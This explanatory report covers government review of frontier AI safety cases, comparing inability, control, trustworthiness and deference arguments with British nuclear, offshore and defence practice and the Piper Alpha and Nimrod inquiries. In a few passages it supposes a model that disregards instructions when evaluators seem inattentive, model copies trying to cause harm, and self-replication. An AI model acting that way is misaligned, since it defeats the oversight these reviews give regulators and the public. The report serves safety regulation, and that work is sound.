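# Government review of AI developers' safety cases: procedure and standards of evidence

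## What a safety case is and what it means for a government to review one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that wants to build or run the system writes the case, usually before a major decision such as opening a plant or releasing a product. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways review such cases before granting a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies in these industries had mostly shown safety by following fixed design rules, and critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine their systems as a whole.

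Interest in using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rose in 2024. That year AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, planned a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and might later have to submit a structured case that the run itself is acceptably safe. To judge such a case, a government needs assessors, who are members of a government body's own technical staff.

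### The definition and its four parts

Buhl and colleagues take their definition from British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), also known as Defence Standard 00-56, requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The ministry has since reissued the standard, and it repeats the wording in its online guidance for project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Another clause of the 2007 text requires the contractor to argue that the evidence is sufficient, and to match the argument to the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Frontier models are complex and unfamiliar, and perhaps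 high-risk too, so the same clause would require a lot from an AI developer.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate each part with an invented model. The *scope* states what the case covers. Their model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone with a free account can use it through the developer's servers, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for a certain amount of further training, and must write a new case once the model exceeds these allowances.

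The *objective* defines "safe enough". In the example, the chance that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must be below one in ten million a year. The *argument* breaks this objective into checkable claims. Here, the developer argues that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a set of "red lines". The *evidence* includes a report on the developer's search for risks, experts' views on where the red lines belong, test results with the test script, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much later improvements could increase the model's capabilities.

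Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, and it is hard to see how evidence of this kind could yield a figure like one in ten million. It takes several inferences to get from a model's failure on a test of hacking skill to the probability of a thousand deaths. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to rely instead on qualitative objectives, or on proxies such as capability thresholds, until methods improve. An assessor who reads a precise number at the top of a case should therefore look first for the step that produces it.

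ASEMS distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and it grows through the life of the system. The report summarises the case at one moment. Officials can sign off the report but not the evidence itself, and an assessor who reads only the report has not seen all the argument and evidence.

Two notations for drawing the argument are common. Goal Structuring Notation is a flow chart that runs from the top claim, called a goal, through lower goals to the evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses it for AI, with rectangles for goals, parallelograms for the strategy that justifies each breakdown, and an optional probability at every node. The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, uses "argument" more narrowly to mean the justification that ties one particular claim to one particular piece of evidence.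 Engineers often draw such diagrams for systems made of several systems, such as a model that depends on a separate monitoring program. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises them to record the interactions, for instance as an assumption that system A is safe given a certain configuration of system B. A diagram makes a bad inference easier to find, though it doesn't prevent one.

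### The burden of proof

Affirmative safety is the rule that a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows that it is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the mere absence of clear evidence of danger. The difference matters most when evidence is weak. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, but the test is so crude that nobody can tell what a better one would have found. If the government had to prove danger, the release would go ahead. Under the affirmative rule, the developer has not shown that the model is safe enough, and the assessor only has to point out the gap in the evidence.

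A record without accidents does not make up for such a gap either. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but Feynman objected that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

Under the proposal, the regulator names the categories of risk and sets an acceptable threshold for each. The developer then has to show that its development and deployment practices keep every risk below its threshold. The proposal's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that gravely threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

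They sort the technical evidence for such a showing by its source. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, and is stronger when the test inputs are more numerous, varied and representative. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internals. For example, a regulator might give a developer two models with identical outputs, one trained to follow instructions and the other to disregard instructions when the evaluator seems inattentive, and ask the developer to tell the models apart by examining their internals. Developmental evidence comes from the training process, ideally as a mathematical proof that the process produces a system with certain safety properties. Much of this was still at the research stage when they wrote. They knew of no finding about model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems.

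Wasil and colleagues also want operational evidence about the company, including its security against theft of the model's weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who has them run the model), its plans for involving government officials in emergencies, and its safety culture, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses at nuclear sites through observation, interviews and surveys. AISI similarly holds that a full case for a current system would include arguments about safety culture and staff training. The defence guidance, however, treats arguments from explicit evidence about the product as generally more credible than appeals to the process that produced it. An assessor who follows that ranking would accept good culture as a reason to trust a developer's test results, but not as a substitute for them.

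The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework covers some of the same topics, but it is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk, so an assessor could not fail a company under it.

### Risk thresholds and ALARP

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a regulator does not permit an activity, usually stated as the probability of a given harm over a given time. Wasil and colleagues give illustrative figures without a time period, but a limit of one in 100,000 per year is very different from one in 100,000 per model or for the whole industry. Clymer and colleagues tie their threshold to a deployment window, the period for which a system may run before reassessment. They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If the window is a year, that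 is ten thousand times as permissive as Buhl and colleagues' figure of one in ten million, for harm of roughly comparable size. All of these numbers are examples rather than recommendations, but their spread suggests that the literature of 2024 was far from agreeing on a figure. Clymer and colleagues do insist that the acceptable probability must fall as the harm grows worse, and they point to aviation, where a matrix combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity.

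A threshold alone would let a developer stop reducing risk as soon as it met the threshold. British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the term's meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The mine owner had to show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. In practice, HSE says, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as affirmative safety would. An AI developer that could add a monitoring system at moderate cost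 would have to add it, or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if its model already met the threshold.

Regulators often combine the two ideas by sorting risks into bands. Buhl and colleagues describe an upper band of unacceptable risk, a middle band in which the company must take every reasonable precaution, and a lower band that requires no further action. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence was stricter and required contractors to reduce all risks as low as reasonably practicable, including those in the lowest band. A government that used bands for AI would have to decide whether an assessor may stop asking questions once a risk looks small.

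### Who writes, who tests and who decides

The developer writes the case, the assessor tests it, and a decision-maker (an official, a board or a minister) permits, restricts or refuses the activity. Buhl and colleagues note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides. These are still separate roles that need different information. Under the defence guidance, the person who approves a safety case report needs a short summary of how strong and complete the arguments are, while a regulator needs far more technical detail. A safety case may also properly end in the conclusion that a system is not safe enough. The duty holder, the person accountable for operating the system, then decides whether to use it anyway, which military necessity can justify. ASEMS requires anyone who sets aside independent specialist advice to record a reasoned argument for doing so. If ministers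 ever release an AI model against an assessor's advice, a similar record would show whether they disputed the finding or accepted it and judged the benefit worth the risk.

Approval does not shift responsibility, either. Under the same guidance, a project that complies with its regulator remains responsible for safety. This keeps the assessor from becoming a co-author of the case, which is a real danger when the developer knows much more about the system than anyone in government.

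Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers judge whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable and, where the developer has chosen its own objectives, whether it chose well. Reviewers then ask whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the top one, and whether the evidence supports them. They should also check some of the evidence themselves, for instance by repeating selected capability tests. ASEMS says people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, whether or not the developer can later answer it. Clymer and colleagues would also have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the decision-maker hears both sides.

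### Review, testing, auditing and checklists

Reviewing a safety case is different from testing a model, which governments already do through bodies such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A test produces a result, for example that a model completed four of twenty hacking tasks. Reviewers start from such a result and ask whether those twenty tasks represent the attacks that matter, whether the testers elicited the model's full capabilities, and whether the conclusion still holds once millions of people have access. AISI described its safety case research as a complement to its testing.

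An audit of a safety framework checks whether a developer kept to its standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) presents safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in these frameworks. But a developer can follow a poor policy faithfully, so *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues) requires the case to justify the framework as well, by explaining why a model that stays under the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

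A completed checklist shows that the developer took certain steps, but not that the risk is acceptable, which is what the developer claims in a safety case. A checklist that omits a hazard will not reveal it, however carefully the inspector works through the list. The results of tests, audits and checklists can still serve as evidence within a safety case.

### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might make into four types, which they illustrate with someone who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the person is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the person is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the person does not steal. In a deference argument, the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is secure.

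In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team lists the ways in which users or the model itself might cause the harm, and designs safer "proxy tasks" that anyone causing harm in those ways would have to master. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on demonstrations of them. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out a hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability later, and that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues rate such evidence as potentially strong and fairly practical. In March 2024 they called the models of the day "utterly incapable" of catastrophe, but they expect inability arguments to fail for more powerful models, because a system able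 to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of causing harm and relies on the measures around it. These measures are protections against misuse by people, which safeguard arguments address, and containment, which means technical limits on what the model itself can reach or affect. The developer assumes that some users or copies of the model will try to cause harm using the best strategy available to them, and must show that they would fail. The argument holds only if nobody can steal the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the protections.

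In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is the model's behaviour across many test circumstances, which may not predict its behaviour in actual use. Users will collectively try more tricks than the evaluators did, and testing may never turn up a rare input that triggers disastrous behaviour. Deference arguments leave the judgement about safety to an AI adviser that is at least as reliable as human experts. They face the same difficulty, because somebody must first establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

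Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these families of argument in this order as models grow more powerful. A complete case would usually combine them. The developer would define the whole system and its setting, specify the outcomes to rule out, defend its assumptions about deployment, and divide the system into parts. It would then argue that the parts are unlikely to cause such an outcome, either alone or together.

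### Safety cases or fixed rules

A government could instead tell developers exactly which tests to run and which protections to install. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better, mainly because experts have little confidence about which precise measures would reduce the risk enough. A rule that is hard to change can lock in a precaution that turns out to be useless or inadequate. Developers would also have no incentive to do more than the rules require. They hold most of the expertise and information, so it is efficient to make them work out what safety requires. They also have ample money to bear the cost, and there are few enough of them that a regulator can give each case proper attention.

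Buhl and colleagues concede that reviewing safety cases has considerable drawbacks compared with setting detailed rules. Compliance depends on the regulator's judgement, which makes enforcement less consistent and leaves developers less certain of their legal position. Outsiders find it harder to check the regulator's work, because cases are long and technical and may stay partly secret. Each case needs its own review, which takes a great deal of staff time, although writing good rules and keeping them current is expensive too. Inadequate cases will sometimes pass. Relying on judgement also leaves room for undue favours, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may come to depend on the industry for its knowledge. Buhl and colleagues think rule-making is also open to capture, since lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of rules than the review of a case.

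They suggest using rules where the risks are well understood and safety cases at the frontier. Practices that work well in safety cases would then become rules for later models of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues show how a rule can be derived from a safety argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to securing its model weights in particular ways if a model could survive and replicate on the internet. This commitment rests on the argument that a model is likely safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough. A regulator that keeps a record of the argument can tell when the rule no longer makes sense.

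There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical work and a generally favourable opinion among practitioners, who have a stake in the method. They also cite critics who hold that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so difficult to write and review. The harder problem for a government is that developers know more than regulators. That is a good reason to make developers write the case, but it is also a reason to doubt that a regulator will notice what they left out. Buhl and colleagues accept this and advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have the skill and staff to judge them. In the meantime, they suggest provisional bodies that comment on cases without making decisions.

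## How nuclear, offshore and other regulators review safety cases

Nuclear regulators also deal with companies that know their own plants better than any official does. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and publishes its instructions to the inspectors who assess safety cases. It oversees a small industry. According to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, three companies hold the site licences for the country's nuclear installations, which include nine operating reactors.

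### The principles inspectors apply

Nobody may install a reactor without a licence from ONR, and the standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Inspectors judge adequacy using ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which runs to 225 pages in its 2020 revision. More detailed technical assessment guides explain how to apply it. ONR has since put a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* describes the new edition as a way to get safety cases that focus on safety outcomes and waste less effort on paperwork.

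Most of the principles are not law. In its 2026 draft, ONR makes inspectors responsible for choosing which principles apply to a given plant, and asks for an overall balance of safety rather than rigid compliance with each one. A company may take a different approach if it demonstrates an equivalent outcome. ONR also asks for a "balanced" case, meaning one that covers weaknesses and uncertainty as well as strengths. If AI substantially influenced the content or analysis of a case, the owner should tell the reader. This rule would matter more for an AI developer than for a reactor owner, because the developer might well use its own model to draft a case about that model.

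### How a design assessment begins

A company that wants to sell a new reactor in Britain can ask for a Generic Design Assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine the design before anyone has chosen a site. The process is voluntary, but the government expects designers to use it. A minister must ask the regulators to start. In September 2026, the energy department directed them to begin assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). ONR also offers companies early meetings. The first lasts one day, and ONR expects to turn some applicants away after it.

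ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the work into three steps. In the first, which takes about 12 months, ONR and the company agree the scope and timetable, and the company identifies where its documents fall short of British expectations. In the second, also about 12 months, inspectors examine the main claims and methods for "showstoppers" that could rule the design out. In the third, which takes about 24 months, inspectors sample the detailed evidence. Before each step, the company must review its own readiness, and ONR lets the next step begin only when the work in every technical topic is ready.

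These readiness reviews control the progress of the assessment. The hold points that bind the company come later. These are stages that work may not pass until the regulator agrees. Even a company with a site licence needs ONR's specific permission before it starts any construction related to nuclear safety.

ONR will not assess everything a company offers. It would decline to review a control system on its own, for example, because its inspectors could not reach a balanced judgement without considering the surrounding plant and analysis. For the same reason, an assessor could say little about a filter that blocks dangerous requests without knowing what the model behind it can do. ONR also avoids assessing designs that are too immature, because its staff could end up helping to design the reactor.

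The company must fix the design at an agreed date and list every document that defines it, and the safety case must match that design exactly. The company must sort any later changes by their possible effect on safety and alert ONR to the more significant ones. It also keeps a master list of the current version of every document. Each step has a cut-off date for new information. Without these controls, an inspector might spend months reviewing a document that the company had already replaced.

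A full assessment typically covers 22 topics, including chemistry, structural integrity, human factors and security. Specialists write separate reports on their own topics. The ONR inspector who wrote the report on hazards that arise inside a plant calls it "my assessment" and describes it as one input into the overall decision. ONR can also hire contractors and commission its own calculations to check the company's, both at the company's expense, but only ONR can make the regulatory decision.

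### How an inspector reads a case

ONR's *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises inspectors to start by working out what a good submission would have to cover, based on the law, known good practice and the nature of the plant, rather than by reading the company's submission straight through. They should then compare the submission with that list. This helps them find omissions, which are often the most serious faults and which companies seldom mention. It also exposes assumptions that the company never stated.

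An inspector can rarely check a whole submission. Dallas recommends a broad review of the top-level claims and arguments, then sampling mostly from areas of high significance, novelty or uncertainty. In one technique, the "deep thin slice", the inspector follows a narrow subject through several layers of references to the original data. For an AI safety case, the inspector could trace a single claim, such as that a model cannot plan the synthesis of a toxin, from the summary to the records of individual test runs.

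Documents can also differ from the plant, so inspectors check the plant itself. Three or four samples are generally enough. The inspector should choose them, or at least ensure that the company cannot pick favourable ones. An inspector short of time should take fewer samples but examine each just as thoroughly. Dallas regards any weakness found as "most unlikely to be an isolated case", so the inspector then checks further samples for that weakness alone.

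Small samples are good for finding faults that are common across a company's work. If half of a plant's procedures share a fault and the inspector picks four at random, the chance of missing it is one in sixteen. If only one procedure in fifty has the fault, the chance is about 92%. Inspectors do better than random selection because they look where a failure would matter most, but the method still depends on bad work in one place indicating bad work elsewhere. Dallas supports this assumption with professional experience and gives no figures on how often the method succeeds. An AI developer could test carefully and still overlook one rare input that defeats its protections, and a detailed check of a small sample of its records would probably miss that input too.

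Under the guide, an inspector may accept a spoken assurance without documents on any of several grounds, for instance that the case would stand without it, that it states a plain fact rather than an opinion, or that the speaker has direct knowledge and the authority to speak for the company. The written record should name the speaker, partly to remind them that they are responsible for what they said. If the point is central to the case, the company must produce evidence, even if that means repeating the work behind the original assertion.

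Dallas lets a company's deadline affect which case an inspector takes up first, but not the scope or depth of the assessment. The company must normally approve the case through its own committees and independent reviewers before ONR assesses it, and ONR must base its final assessment on the approved version. Inspectors should not hesitate to reject a submission that is too badly organised to show that the plant is safe. They may explain what the law requires and what good practice looks like, but the company must devise its own solution.

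### Questions, ratings and the decision

ONR sorts its questions to the company into three grades. It uses a Regulatory Query to ask for clarification or more information, without implying a fault. It raises a Regulatory Observation when it finds a potential shortfall that needs new work, and a Regulatory Issue when the potential shortfall is serious enough to prevent approval of the design. The company must respond to an Observation or an Issue with a plan that includes a timetable. ONR publishes its Observations and Issues with the commercial and security details removed, so outsiders can see the inspectors' concerns during the review.

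Inspectors also rate each formal submission green, amber or red. Green leads to a recommendation to grant permission. Amber means the inspector considers withholding it, and red means withholding it, or ordering a shutdown if the company wrote the case to justify continued operation. The rating applies to the submission as first formally supplied, so a company gets no credit for improvements that ONR's inspectors prompted. Dallas wants any follow-up to focus on why the company's own checks failed.

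Inspectors decide whether a case is good enough mainly by comparing it with relevant good practice, meaning practices that ONR has already judged to meet the legal duty. They must be able to defend their decision in court or at an inquiry after an accident, where the test is whether a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have carried out the same assessment. Any accident is likely to happen long after the review, so even a sound judgement may be impossible to defend if it was poorly recorded.

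A design assessment can end in several ways. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means it is confident that the design can be built and operated acceptably safely and securely on a suitable site. An interim confirmation lists significant problems that the company must solve before construction. A company that wants a less complete review can aim for a statement of ONR's view so far. ONR's *Active assessments* records such statements for GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 in December 2025 and Holtec's SMR-300 in March 2026. ONR can also refuse. A dissatisfied company may take its complaint up to the Chief Nuclear Inspector and then ask for a formal review of how ONR reached the decision.

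None of these outcomes is legally binding. ONR takes a confirmation into account when someone later applies to build the reactor, and it does not reassess the same material unless the design changes. The confirmation lasts ten years, unless new information undermines it. The licensee remains responsible for safety throughout.

### One completed assessment: the UK HPR1000

China General Nuclear and the French company EDF proposed the UK HPR1000, a pressurised water reactor, for a site at Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex. The assessment followed an older four-step procedure. According to ONR's timeline, the steps began in January 2017, November 2017, November 2018 and February 2020, and ONR confirmed the design in February 2022, five years after the assessment started.

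According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), more than 40 specialist inspectors worked on the last step alone. In that step, the company submitted over 3,400 documents, roughly 80 per inspector, so ONR sampled them. Over the whole assessment, ONR held more than 900 technical meetings with the company and raised 1,681 Queries (requests for information) and 56 Observations (potential shortfalls). The company made 95 design changes as a result.

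ONR found no fundamental shortfall, but it left 243 findings for whoever eventually builds the reactor. ONR records a finding where the general case is sufficient but some further evidence has to wait, so not all of these are defects. The evidence may depend, for instance, on the site, the operator's choices or equipment that a supplier has yet to design. ONR can defer so much because it will control construction and operation later.

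In reply to a freedom of information request, ONR (2022) put its own cost for the assessment at £41.9 million, including about £9.3 million for 26 contracts with outside contractors. The three earlier assessments cost ONR between £31.0 million and £34.5 million each. These figures exclude the Environment Agency's costs and those of the company, which ONR expects to be significantly higher than its own charges. The company also pays ONR's bill. ONR explains in *How we charge for nuclear regulation* that it recovers its full costs from industry, including staff training.

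Later reviews have not been much quicker. ONR first expected its assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR's small modular reactor to take 53 months, ending in August 2026, and later revised this to 57 months, ending in December 2026.

These numbers measure effort, and it is harder to say how much that effort improved safety. After criticism of changes to the earlier UK EPR design, which included greater use of concrete and steel, ONR reviewed a sample and concluded that the changes were proportionate, but it was judging its own work. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) was much more critical of nuclear regulation in general. It blamed high costs and delay partly on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success, and partly on a preference for elaborate procedure over results. An AI regulator that copied ONR's paperwork could develop the same faults, and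 the habits of individual inspectors are probably most worth copying.

### Offshore oil and gas

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore regulation after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Under the offshore safety case regulations of 2015, nobody may operate an installation in British waters until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the government's offshore environmental regulator have jointly accepted its safety case. The operator of a new production platform must submit the case at least six months before operation starts, unless the regulators agree to a shorter period.

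HSE publishes assessment principles for these cases, as ONR does for nuclear ones. Acceptance means HSE is satisfied that the operator's approach, if followed, can control the risks. HSE does not guarantee the result, and the operator keeps the legal duty to control the risks. The operator must have independent specialists verify the equipment that matters most for preventing a major accident, so the authorities do not do all the checking themselves. A material change needs fresh acceptance, and the operator must review the whole case at least every five years.

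Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, reviews safety cases under statutory time limits. The 2009 offshore safety regulations gave it 90 days to decide on a new case and 30 days on a revised one. It could instead tell the operator that it needed longer and propose a timetable, and a late decision was still valid. It could also require independent validation of a new facility, and had to give the operator a chance to change and resubmit a case before rejecting it. Such deadlines protect companies from open-ended delay. They are workable because the regulator sees many facilities of similar types and operators do much of the checking before they submit a case.

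### Infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used safety cases for a single type of product, infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA had received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009. In 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case with each new pump, and it confirmed this in its final guidance of 2014. The guidance lists kinds of hazard that the case should address, such as software faults, electrical failures and user errors. Because manufacturers start from the same list, a reviewer can quickly see whether one has skipped a hazard.

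The FDA reviews the safety case within an older procedure that has a different legal test. Most pumps reach the American market when the agency finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. A favourable decision therefore does not establish that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which the British regimes would require. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The guidance is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may offer the same information in another form.

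| | British reactor design | British offshore | Australian offshore (2009 rules) | US infusion pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the review | The company | The operator, through fees | Operators, through levies | The manufacturer's fee and public funds |
| Time | About four years planned; five for the UK HPR1000 | Submission six months before a new production platform operates | 90 days for a new case, 30 for a revision, both extendable | Target of 90 days, excluding the manufacturer's time |
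| Meaning of a favourable decision | ONR is confident the design can be acceptably safe; no binding legal force | The approach can control the risks; operation may begin | The case suits the facility and meets the regulations; operation may begin | The pump is substantially equivalent to one on sale |
| Who stays responsible | The licensee | The operator | The operator | The manufacturer |
| What forces a revision | Design changes, new information or expiry after ten years | Material changes, an official direction or the five-year review | Significant changes, the regulator's request or five years | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

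### Features that rest on conditions AI lacks

The long timetable is the hardest feature to transfer to AI. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical AI safety case allowed for only a year of improvements before the developer had to write a new one, and an assessment on the scale of the UK HPR1000's would take several times as long. The Australian and American deadlines show that regulators can decide within months, but their assessors judge familiar kinds of equipment, while a frontier model can have abilities that no earlier model had.

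The practice of reviewing a frozen design should transfer to AI models fairly easily, because a model's weights are a file and a developer can identify the exact version under review more easily than a reactor designer can. But the prompts, tools and monitoring around the model may change every week, so a ten-year confirmation would make little sense, and an assessor would need something like ONR's change controls to know when the approved system had become a different one.

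Reviewing a safety case depends most on knowing how things fail. ONR's inspectors can compare a case with practices that worked elsewhere, and the FDA could list the hazards of a pump because thousands of pumps had already failed. Dallas treats good practice as only a starting point when a case falls outside the circumstances in which that practice developed. Much of an AI case would fall outside them. The legal test of the reasonable, qualified inspector also becomes vague when there is no settled qualification for inspectors.

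Deferring questions depends on the same slow pace. ONR could leave 243 findings open because years of construction and several further permissions lay ahead. An AI developer may release a model to millions of people shortly after testing it, so users would already bear the risk from any question the assessor left open.

Inspectors can do most of their document review without these conditions. They can write down what a case should contain before opening it, choose the samples, trace a claim to its data, record who gave an assurance, and rate the developer's first formal version. Regulators can also charge the developer for the review even when the technology changes quickly. These methods do require enough trained staff and a legal right to the underlying evidence.

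Nuclear security is closer to the problem of AI misuse than nuclear safety is, because both involve adversaries who plan deliberately. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, holds that the risk from such an "intelligent adversary" does not lend itself to numerical estimates in the way that many safety hazards do, and it does not use the ALARP framework for security decisions. Its inspectors instead judge whether a site's protections achieve defined security outcomes against a threat that the government has specified. An AI developer who offers an annual probability of successful misuse is therefore claiming more precision than ONR expects for security at a nuclear site.

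## What accident inquiries and studies of reviewers have found

An accident inquiry traces a disaster back to the decisions that led to it, including those of the officials whose job was to prevent it. Inquiries can show in detail how one review failed, but not how often reviews fail, because governments rarely investigate plants that have not had a disaster. Surveys and statistics cover many more installations, but most record what people believe or predict about safety, and few count accidents or deaths.

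### Piper Alpha

Explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month public inquiry, and Vielvoye (1990) reported its findings in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Night-shift workers had tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that the pump's relief line was missing a safety valve, and the cover fitted in its place leaked. The platform's permit system, which was meant to stop one job from endangering another, failed, and so did the exchange of information at the shift change. Poor handovers had already drawn criticism after a death in September 1987.

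The Department of Energy, then responsible for offshore safety, had no safety case to review. Its inspectors visited the platform and checked a sample of what they found there, most recently in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Even allowing for the sampling, Cullen judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". They had missed clear deficiencies. He blamed this partly on a lack of staff and guidance, but he also doubted that the department could ever learn from this type of inspection how well a company managed safety. An inspector can spot a corroded pipe on a single visit, but has to ask about training, records and supervision to learn whether the night shift knows what the day shift has dismantled.

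Politicians also disputed staffing. In a Commons exchange recorded in Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, the opposition MP Frank Dobson asked the energy secretary, John Wakeham, to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham answered that the department had 60 inspectors by then, twice as many as in 1980, and that it faced stiff competition for people with the same skills. An AI regulator would face similar competition, and would probably be at a greater disadvantage.

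Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. He also recommended that operators audit their own safety management, and that a single regulator within HSE check some of those audits and carry out others itself. The inquiry gave Britain a reason to try safety cases offshore, but no evidence about whether they work, because Piper Alpha never had one.

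### Nimrod

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He later summarised it for the nuclear industry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

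BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The inquiry called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*. The ministry accepted the safety case at a PowerPoint session when 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, were still open or lacked proper mitigation. A reviewer who had asked which hazards remained open, and why, would have had a good chance of finding the fatal one. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

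None of the staff at the Nimrod's home base, including those who flew and maintained it, had contributed to its safety case, and very few knew the case existed. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. The case relied on what Haddon-Cave calls "archaeology", a search through decades-old design and compliance documents. These could show what the designers had intended but little about the condition of an ageing aircraft.

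Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long and repetitive, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some were written by consultants who had never seen the equipment. He called the result "paper safety", meaning that people produced documents at the expense of real safety and took false comfort from them. He also found that audits tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

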